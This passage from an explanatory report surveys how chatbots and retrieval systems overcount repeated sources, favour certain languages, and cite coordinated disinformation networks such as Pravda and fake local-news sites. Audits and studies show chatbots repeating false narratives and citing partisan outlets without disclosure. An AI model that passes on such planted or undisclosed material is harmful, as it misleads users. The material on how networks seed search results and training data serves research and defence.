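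When information was not repeated, the models consistently ranked governments first as a source and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways, while still showing the government's table only once. The table below shows how much the models' source preference changed on average.

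| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

Repeating one user's table changed the models' preference by 30 points, although repetition adds no evidence. Naming a second user, which could add some evidence, changed it by only about six points. The number of times the text appeared affected the models much more than the number of people behind it. With either form of repetition, all 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government's. Models also mostly preferred an unattributed claim that appeared twice to an attributed claim that appeared once.

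Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it repeated, sometimes even when they know its source is poor.

When the prompt included a warning to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition, the models' preferences moved back towards the government source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. The effect was larger when one user had posted twice than when two users agreed, which is reasonable because two users might really be two sources.

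Training worked better in Gemma 3 4B, the only model on which Schuster and colleagues tried it. They trained a copy of the model to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. In tests with governments and social media users as sources, and a prompt to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

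The training may have a drawback, because the trained model also treated two tables from different users more like one table with two names above it. That would be an improvement if one user had copied the other, but if both had seen the event themselves, the model would be discarding real confirmation. Nothing in the training data could teach it to tell these cases apart.

Some features of this setting make repetition more likely to sway the models. The tables were identical in form, both answers were equally plausible, and the models had to choose immediately, without reasoning. A longer article gives a reader other reasons to prefer one account, and a chatbot can report that its sources disagree.

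### Repetition without a rival answer

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, August 2026) found almost no effect of repetition when every document in the prompt supported the correct answer. Its 1,900 questions were about invented events, so the four models had no memorized answers to compete with the documents. Without documents, they answered between 1.7% and 4.0% of the questions correctly.

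Each model then received one to five documents. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres: news, social media, corporate text, encyclopedia and blog.

| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
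| Five paraphrases | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Adding four extra copies did not improve accuracy, and slightly lowered it for Llama 3.2 3B. Adding paraphrases reliably improved accuracy only for the smallest model. Adding documents from other genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points.

These results are consistent with the other two studies because the task is different. When there is no competing answer, the model only has to find the correct one, and if it misses a fact in one document, it will probably miss it in an exact copy. In GroupQA the repeated claim competes with the model's own first answer, and in the tables of Schuster and colleagues it competes with another source. Repetition therefore seems to mainly affect which answer the model chooses, so a test with only true passages can easily miss this effect.

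The gains from diverse documents also do not show that the models recognise independent confirmation. Ross and colleagues attribute the gains to genre alone, after checking that they persist when no document contains the answer's exact words. In that check, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 252 questions rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres. But models extract answers much more easily from some genres than from others. Averaged over the four models, accuracy from a single document was 80.4% for encyclopedia entries and 53.2% for social media posts. Adding genres raises the chance that at least one document states the fact in a form the model can use, which could produce the whole gain even if the model does not weigh evidence. A comparison with five separately written documents of the same genre would help to test this explanation.

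The practical advice is the same either way, because copies take up space in the prompt that other documents could use, and in this experiment the other documents were far more useful. Duplication may also affect which document the model credits for its answer. Ross and colleagues cite *CUE-R*, a 2026 study in which duplicating a retrieved passage left overall correctness unchanged but shifted how the model attributed its answer.

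### Recognising a shared source and using that knowledge

A model could overcount evidence because it doesn't notice that passages share a source, or because it notices and counts them all anyway. Two studies from October 2026 point to the second possibility. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, by Krishna and colleagues, looks at how models check medical claims when several documents may report the same clinical trial. Krishna and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to evidence from the same trial. *What Counts as Evidence?*, by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, examines how models use signs of where evidence came from and how reliable it is. According to Shao and colleagues, both studies show that a model can recognise such signs without using them in its answer.

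If so, labelling passages by source will not be enough. The model also has to use the labels to give dependent passages less weight, and it can overcorrect. *Copies or Sources?*, another October study, by Gao and colleagues, compares models' conclusions with exact probabilities. Shao and colleagues report that statements about sources in the prompt sometimes weakened the effect of documents that really were distinct, by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. That loss is small compared with the 0.62 that one independent report is worth if it is right 65% of the time.

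The models tested by Naphade, by Schuster and colleagues, and by Ross and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small enough for an operator to run on its own machines. Newer and larger models do better in some conditions. When Shao and colleagues told the models how reliable and how dependent the reports were, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still overcounted. Retrieved web pages don't come with figures for reliability or dependence. When the prompt still gave the reliability but described the dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 and Sol matched the exact answer much less often.

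A model that discounts obvious copies may still fail to discount reworded ones. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims from three differently worded reports more often than claims from three identical ones, even though differently worded reports can come from the same source.

### When the same agent searches again

Repeated runs of an agent can also be dependent. An operator who doubts an agent's answer can run it again to see whether it gives the same one, but the runs use the same model and search tool, so they tend to find the same pages. If a false article ranks first for the obvious query, twenty runs may all read it, and their agreement then provides little more evidence than the article alone.

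Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ArcticSwarm*, measured the overlap between passages retrieved in repeated runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Their agents used Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. One run retrieved 81 distinct passages per question on average, and ten independent runs together retrieved 362. Ten runs with no overlap would have retrieved 810, so the ten runs found about as many distinct passages as four and a half non-overlapping runs would have.

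This measures coverage, not the effective number of sources. Overlap does no harm when two runs both find the one page that contains the answer. But if they retrieve different passages that repeat one report, the count overstates how much information they found.

The answers show that the runs were far from independent. A single run was right 48.4% of the time. If the runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every question, about ten of every twenty would have given the right answer, and a vote would almost always have picked it as long as the wrong answers were scattered. A vote over twenty runs actually scored 62.5%. All twenty runs failed on 174 of the 830 questions, which would almost never happen with independent runs at this success rate.

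Repeated runs of a model tend to make the same errors partly because their searches overlap, but also because some questions are much harder than others and every run has the same knowledge gaps. Switching to another company's model might help less than hoped, since Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and providers differ.

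Agents become more dependent when they read each other's findings. ArcticSwarm gives its agents different tasks and can stop an agent from reading the others' posts on a shared board while it works. Ten agents retrieved 804 distinct passages per question with this restriction and 618 without it. When the first candidate answer on the board was wrong, teams kept it to the end in 22.3% of runs with the restriction and 32.2% without it.

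## Coordinated publishing networks and the answers of public chatbots

Experimenters wrote or copied most of the misleading passages described so far. On the open web, such passages can come from a coordinated network, a set of outlets under common direction that publish the same claims while appearing separate. The best-known example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains in it. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

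When a chatbot's search returns a page from a coordinated publishing network, the chatbot may repeat a false claim as true. It may also cite the page, even in an answer that rejects the claim, or fail to disclose who runs the site, which matters even if everything on the page is true. Auditors count these failures separately, and the rate of one is a poor guide to the rates of the others.

### How a network reaches an answer

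A chatbot that searches the web can only find pages that its search engine has indexed, and it mostly reads those that rank near the top. A network that publishes on more domains has more chances to rank high. When several of its pages appear in the same results, they also look like separate sources, and repeated claims have more influence on a model's answer. Translation software and language models make the pages cheap to produce.

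Volume should matter most in a data void, a topic on which so few reliable documents exist that unreliable ones dominate the search results. Obscure subjects are often data voids, and so are events that a propagandist has just invented, because nobody else writes about them until a fact-checker notices them.

NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network that seems to have been designed for chatbots to read. The security firm VisionHeight identified 37 websites that promoted candidates, mostly Democrats, in the 2026 US midterm elections. All were set up on September 15, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one candidate for the House of Representatives. Hundreds of articles then appeared in batches, many in a question-and-answer format that chatbots tend to cite. The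 sites explicitly let AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) copy their text, and each had a plain-text list of its articles. Many news organisations block those crawlers, so such sites may face less competition.

However, a publisher doesn't need many domains to be cited in chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a single election site that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

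Claims can also reach a chatbot through a more respectable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, cited Pravda domains as sources. A chatbot could pick up a Pravda claim from one of these articles or notes without opening a Pravda page.

### Retrieved text and training data

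A network's articles can also enter a model's training data, and press accounts often confuse this route with retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the same work as a finding about training data. The difference matters because a company can block a domain from its chatbot's searches at once, but it can't easily remove a claim the model has already learned.

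DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) examined whether Pravda articles could reach chatbots through training data by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly release of roughly two billion items contained all of them, they would make up only about one in 50,000 items. That share could still matter on a subject that few others write about.

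A text's presence in the archive doesn't prove that any model learned from it, because developers filter what they use. DFRLab looked for memorised text by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about Ukrainian biological laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It also completed a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word and reproduced phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public-relations firms linked to a pro-China network. But it reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site from another Russian operation, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages were archived.

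The method couldn't test Pravda because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab still concludes that the archived Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. Its results are less decisive, because a few texts reached the model but a much larger body of text apparently did not.

Auditors of a chatbot that searches the web usually can't tell whether a false claim came from its training data or from retrieval, though the dates sometimes make this clear. When NPR tested chatbots on October 22 and 23, little more than five weeks after the 37 sites went up, ChatGPT was already citing them, so retrieval is the only plausible explanation.

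### Two audits of the Pravda network

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, using 15 false narratives that Pravda had spread. According to The Decoder, 33.5% of the chatbots' answers repeated the false narrative, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive. Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI* reports that seven of the ten chatbots directly cited Pravda articles.

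The 33.5% depends heavily on what NewsGuard asked. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt. An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malign prompt comes from someone who wants to produce and spread it. If the three are equally common, a rate of one third would fit chatbots that fail equally often on every kind of prompt, but also chatbots that always fail on malign prompts and never on the others. NewsGuard defends the mixture by saying that all three kinds of user exist, which is true, but an average over them doesn't estimate the risk to any one of them.

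NewsGuard also stands to gain commercially if people believe that chatbots choose their sources badly. Its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out. This interest makes it more important that outsiders can check the prompts and the scoring, though it doesn't make the company's figures wrong.

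Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also accused NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated the claim. The Decoder's breakdown lists the two separately, which suggests that this second criticism is at least partly unfair.

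Their own audit, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, produced much lower figures. On April 22, 2025, they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 English prompts. They ran the full set on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site to support the false claim.

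The false claims and the Pravda citations came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which accounts for about 14 of the 21 such answers. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Since Copilot gave only 104 of the answers, it must have cited Pravda in close to a third of them, compared with 8% overall. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, only one explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

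Alyukov and colleagues compared three types of prompt to find out whether the citations came from successful manipulation, often called "LLM grooming", or from data voids.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Written to match obscure details in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

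They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have turned up for all types of prompt. Instead it turned up only for narrow questions that closely matched its own stories, on details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available.

The pattern is clear, but the 416 answers provide little more information than one answer for each of the 52 prompt-chatbot pairs would, because three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict on a repeated prompt about 96% of the time. Only three prompts covered broad claims. The researchers call the study preliminary and say they can't rule out other explanations.

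The two explanations are also more compatible than the study suggests. A data void explains why nothing better ranked above the Pravda page, but not why the page was there to be found. A network that republishes everything will have pages in many voids without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda isn't targeting voids, because it mostly translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. NewsGuard describes a more concentrated campaign, in which 3.6 million articles spread 207 false claims, which would be an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim. If Pravda is mainly an aggregator, many of those articles probably have nothing to do with the 207 claims.

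Timing could explain part of the gap between 33.5% and 5%. NewsGuard says that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that later replications find better answers because debunks have since appeared. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and took five of their prompts from it. By then the audit itself may have added to the reliable coverage that chatbots could find. The studies also differ in their chatbots, prompts and scoring, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong.

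### False claims from foreign states, 2024 to 2026

Earlier chatbots avoided some errors by refusing to answer. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, in which ten chatbots gave 570 responses. They repeated the false narrative in 152, repeated it with a disclaimer in 29, debunked it in 245 and refused to answer in 144. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots in the August 2025 audit answered every prompt. Web search had improved some chatbots' answers, but NewsGuard found them more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news, and some confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

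NewsGuard's *Reports* gives a rate of more than 28% across 11 tools for January 2026. The rate in the 2024 audit works out to 32%, counting answers with disclaimers. NewsGuard changes the claims it tests from one audit to the next, so the small difference isn't evidence of progress.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a more informative test. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots in mid-July. NPR scored the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

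On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. When one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots did better than one might expect from NewsGuard's audits, but the questions were also easier, since none came from a user trying to produce propaganda.

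NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a comparison that the other audits lack. Here it counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative in any way, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries, which some search engines place above their links, failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while those of Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed. (Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions.)

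The test was lenient on search engines, which passed if they returned one sound link anywhere on the first page. People who read only the first result or two could do worse, so the chatbots' advantage may be larger for them than NPR found.

Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to debunk the narrative than in answers that succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, or a lack of good sources may have caused both the citations and the failures. Some answers disclosed where a claim came from. When asked about an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI, by contrast, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never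 published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The same is true of every audit here, because auditors pick questions on which a chatbot might fail. The failure rates they report therefore don't measure how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods. Selecting questions can also make chatbots look better than they are. NPR used only narratives that NewsGuard had already identified and checked, and a falsehood that nobody has noticed yet would be harder for a chatbot to reject.

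### Partisan sites that pose as local news

The audits from the 2026 midterm campaign measured citation and disclosure more than false claims. They examined "pink slime" sites, which are partisan but look like independent local newspapers. Tow Center's *Pink Slime* found that most of these sites lack locally reported content and that one network, Metric Media, ran more than 1,100 of them. According to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, NewsGuard counted 1,179 such sites in 2026, compared with 937 daily newspapers still operating in the United States.

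NewsGuard's analysts published their election audit in *Politico* on September 25, 2026. They based their prompts on recent articles from six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of these partisan sites. ChatGPT did so most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

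The analysts asked about subjects that the sites had covered, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. It also doesn't mean that the answers were false. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap isn't good evidence of political bias in the chatbots.

Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, only one identified it as partisan. In some cases the chatbots could have found the site's owner by searching again. Novaknown notes that the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet, had already reported in August that a group called American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*.

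Another search might not have helped with the 37 sites in NPR's October report, because NPR itself couldn't find out who ran them. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories that site had published were about McCann, a warning sign that a chatbot could still have reported without knowing who owned the site. The network's articles linked to voting records and mainstream news for their claims, so the main problem was one-sided selection presented as local reporting.

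NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the ten House races that the fake local outlets covered. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, often alongside better sources such as candidates' own websites, and 17 of those answers cited one of the fake local outlets. It also cited the network every time NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, as one would expect in a data void, since few reporters cover such races.

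Google's Gemini never cited the network, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google's search results either. The difference suggests that whether a chatbot cites such sites depends heavily on the search system behind it. But in early October, at least one of the sites had ranked on Google's first page, above the established election guide Ballotpedia, according to details from NPR's report in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Google said that it had detected a policy violation and acted swiftly.

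OpenAI told NPR that it acts to improve its answers when someone reports a problem. NPR then reran one query five times. ChatGPT cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon* every time, but only some answers still described McCann's affordability plan as the most detailed.

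## When questions and sources are in different languages

Alyukov and colleagues audited the Pravda network with English prompts only, although the network publishes in many languages. A user who asks in Hindi or Korean gets a different mixture of passages, and the generator may also treat the same passages differently. Language can affect which passages the retriever ranks first, which the generator relies on when they conflict, which it cites, and how well it writes the answer. A language preference is a tendency to favour documents in certain languages regardless of their content. It is hard to measure because a system may also use fewer documents in a language for good reasons, such as when few of them are relevant.

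### Daily news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search on same-day news from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they took articles from six BBC services, whose local journalists write their own stories, and had Gemini 3 Flash turn them into multiple-choice questions in the language of the article. On average, the models answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every model did worst in Hindi.

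The citations suggest a reason. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia (3.1% of citations) more often than the most-cited Hindi outlet (2.2%). One BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the models answered from English maritime sources that gave 10 to 12%. The test marked these answers wrong because they did not match the article, though they were faithful to their sources, which may be right for a different year or definition. Web search also helped less in Hindi. Without it, the models lost 31 to 46 points on English questions, while GPT-5 lost only 15 on Hindi ones.

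Part of the gap comes from the study's design. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models handle worse in every language. The gap narrows but remains when stories on similar topics are compared. Suzgun and colleagues also sent every question from servers in the United States, so the search engines may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get. But the neglect of local news also appears outside Hindi. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news there than search engines do.

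Suzgun and colleagues also gave four of the models 100 questions with false premises. One altered question was based on a BBC article about six friends and three guides who had died in an avalanche. It asked who the six survivors were, and one of the options repeated the description of the dead. The correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

| Model | Correct answers | Noticed the false premise |
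|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions the same models scored 88 to 96%. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok often found the true facts without noticing the false premise. However, they counted abstentions as correct, and a model can abstain because its search found nothing useful. All these questions were in English, so we can't tell from them whether a false premise does more damage in a language where search already works badly.

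### Which languages the retriever ranks first

A multilingual retriever turns texts in many languages into vectors in one shared space, where a Korean question should lie close to an English passage that answers it. To find out whether language itself affects the ranking, Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, translated retrieved passages and ranked them again. If a passage rises when only its language has changed, the retriever favours the new language. For each question, their score is

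100 · Σ max(r_before − r_after, 0) / Σ (r_before − 1),

where r is a passage's rank and the sums run over the translated passages. A passage that moves from tenth place to fourth has risen six of a possible nine places.

For English questions, translation into English scored 56.0, compared with 33.0 to 36.6 for translation into seven other languages. For Portuguese questions, translation into English scored 46.6 and translation into Portuguese 39.2. Because the formula counts rises and ignores falls, shuffling a long list at random would give a score of about 33, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

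Translation quality also matters. With a small translation model, passages in English scored higher than passages in Korean even for Korean questions (43.5 versus 41.2). When Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with translations by GPT-4o mini, passages in Korean scored higher (47.2 versus 42.6). Differences in translation quality may therefore explain some of the apparent preference for English.

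Rerankers have a similar bias. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages per question from 13 languages and had a reranker choose five. English and the question's language together filled most of the five places (more than 70% in one part of the paper, around 60% in another). For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the reranker filled the top five places with uninformative passages in the question's language and ranked the decisive passage, which was in another language, tenth.

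To estimate how much the rerankers' language bias lowers answer quality, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, generated a separate answer from each language's best passages and kept the highest-scoring answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6. No reranker could be expected to gain that much, because this procedure allows up to 13 attempts and picks the best by checking them against the correct answer. It also exaggerates how widely the useful evidence is spread across languages, since an easy question that passages in five languages can answer counts equally for all five. The weak correlation between the rerankers' relevance scores and answer quality, below 0.2, is better evidence of a fault in the rerankers. Wang and colleagues then trained a reranker on passages in any language that had led generators to good answers, and report less bias and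 better answers.

### Which account the generator believes

How a model handles passages in two languages depends largely on whether they disagree. In *Where's Waldo?* (October 2026), Ki, Zhang and colleagues built about 12,000 question-answer pairs from facts added to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but missing from the English versions. They gave eight models both articles and asked each question once in English and once in the other language. For each model, they kept only questions about facts that postdated its training and that it could not answer without the articles.

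In the first condition, the English article lacked the fact and the other article contained it. The five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found it about equally often in either question language. Three small open models found it 12 to 18 points more often when the question was in that article's language.

In the second condition, the researchers planted a conflicting version of the fact in the English article, such as a different date or name. On average, the models gave the original fact 55.7 points more often when the question was in the language of the article that stated it. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the articles' roles, putting the original fact in English and the altered one in the other language. GPT-5.5 then gave the original for 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of the others. Two people who asked the same model about the same pair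 of articles would thus usually get different answers if they asked in different languages.

Like repetition, language mattered mainly when passages offered rival answers. A model that finds only one answer uses it, whatever its language, but if it finds two, it seems to favour the one in the language of the question. Exchanging the articles' roles reversed the effect, so the models were not recognising the better account. Favouring the question's language could still be sensible for questions about local affairs, where a local page may be better informed.

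Models also seldom tell the user that the sources disagree. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles, for example an English sentence and a Chinese one that named different people as the singer of an invented band. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the model's choice followed the language. With about 25,000 words of articles, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in 13 of 2,400 questions. The prompt asked for the full name only, which discourages explanations. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction in a smaller test, the models noticed more conflicts but still missed most of them.

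Across 12 models, Russian text was chosen less often than chance would explain, and several models favoured Chinese, especially in the longest collections. Models from China and from Western countries had similar preferences. All the models tended to favour the language of the prompt. Each question was about a name and needed only a short match, so the results show little about how models weigh longer arguments in different languages.

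*Where's Waldo?* reports that additional training on conflicting articles cut the gap between question languages from 63.0 to 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the eight attention heads most associated with the preference cut it only to about 56. The training rewarded the model for giving the original fact in both languages. It did not teach the model to report that the articles disagree, which Ki and colleagues argue a model should do when nothing in the articles shows which one is right.

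### What citation rates can and cannot measure

Citation rates alone cannot show whether a model prefers one language, even when they are compared with the share of passages in each language. Suppose a model receives six English passages and four Swahili ones, and nine of its ten citations go to the English passages. The model may prefer English, the English passages may contain more of the answer, the model may process English more accurately, or any combination of these may be true.

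The same ambiguity affects real data. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, found that Korean passages made up 54.7% of the text that GPT-4o received with Korean questions but only 28.5% of its citations. For questions in traditional Chinese, passages in that language made up 34.1% of the text and 44.9% of the citations. The low citation rate for Korean could reflect a bias against the language or a lack of useful Korean passages. A model used to label the whole collection classified only about a fifth of the passages as directly relevant.

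Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, removed the first of these alternatives by giving every language the same content. They took English questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a set of relevant documents, and collected 792 statements that one document clearly supported. They then translated that document and left the others in English. The model saw the statement followed by an opening bracket and had to supply the document's number. They counted any drop in accuracy when the document was in Swahili as a preference for English.

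| Model | English | French | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
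| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

Accuracy fell for every model in all eight languages tested, including Russian, Spanish and Korean. Only the drop for French in Llama 3.1 8B was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell further when the document was in the middle of the prompt.

The design holds relevance constant but can't distinguish a language preference from poor comprehension. A model that understands Swahili poorly will fail to match an English statement to a Swahili document even if it has no preference, and the drops are largest in the languages where one would expect poor comprehension. The same doubt applies to a second experiment, in which a relevant passage competed with an irrelevant one. Models cited the relevant passage less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English. Ki and colleagues conclude that the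 models favor a passage's language over its relevance, but a model that couldn't understand the relevant passage would make the same mistake.

When the researchers also translated the questions and statements, the preference often shifted from English to the language of the question. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in that language and the others were in English. This might be because the statements shared wording with the cited document, since they had been written from documents in the same language. It can't be explained by the models reading English better.

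*Where's Waldo?* separates comprehension from preference most clearly, at least for the closed models. When only one article contained the fact, these models found it in either language, so they could evidently read both. Their large gap when articles conflicted must therefore come mostly from choosing between accounts they understood. The small open models had a gap even without conflict, so both causes probably contribute.

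### One language, all languages, or translation first

An operator can search only in the user's language, or search in all languages, with or without translating the results. Searching in one language is simple and returns text that the user can check, but it misses information that is unavailable in that language. Li and colleagues compared searching in one language with searching in all languages, without translation, on BordIRLines, which has 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. The questions ask, in each claimant's language, which country a territory belongs to. The results describe older models, from 2024, but newer studies have not replaced the comparison.

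The consistency score is the share of pairs of answers, in different languages, that name the same country. Without retrieval, Cohere's Command-R scored 64.2. Retrieving passages in the question's language raised this to 74.3, and retrieving them in all relevant languages raised it to 78.7. Retrieval in the question's language alone lowered the score of GPT-4o mini from 78.6 to 71.7 and that of GPT-4o from 79.9 to 77.2. These drops would make sense if the Wikipedia in each claimant's language favours that claimant. Retrieval in all relevant languages also reduced geopolitical bias, the tendency to favour different countries in different languages, from 28.7 to 5.9 for Command-R and from 23.6 to 0.9 for GPT-4o mini.

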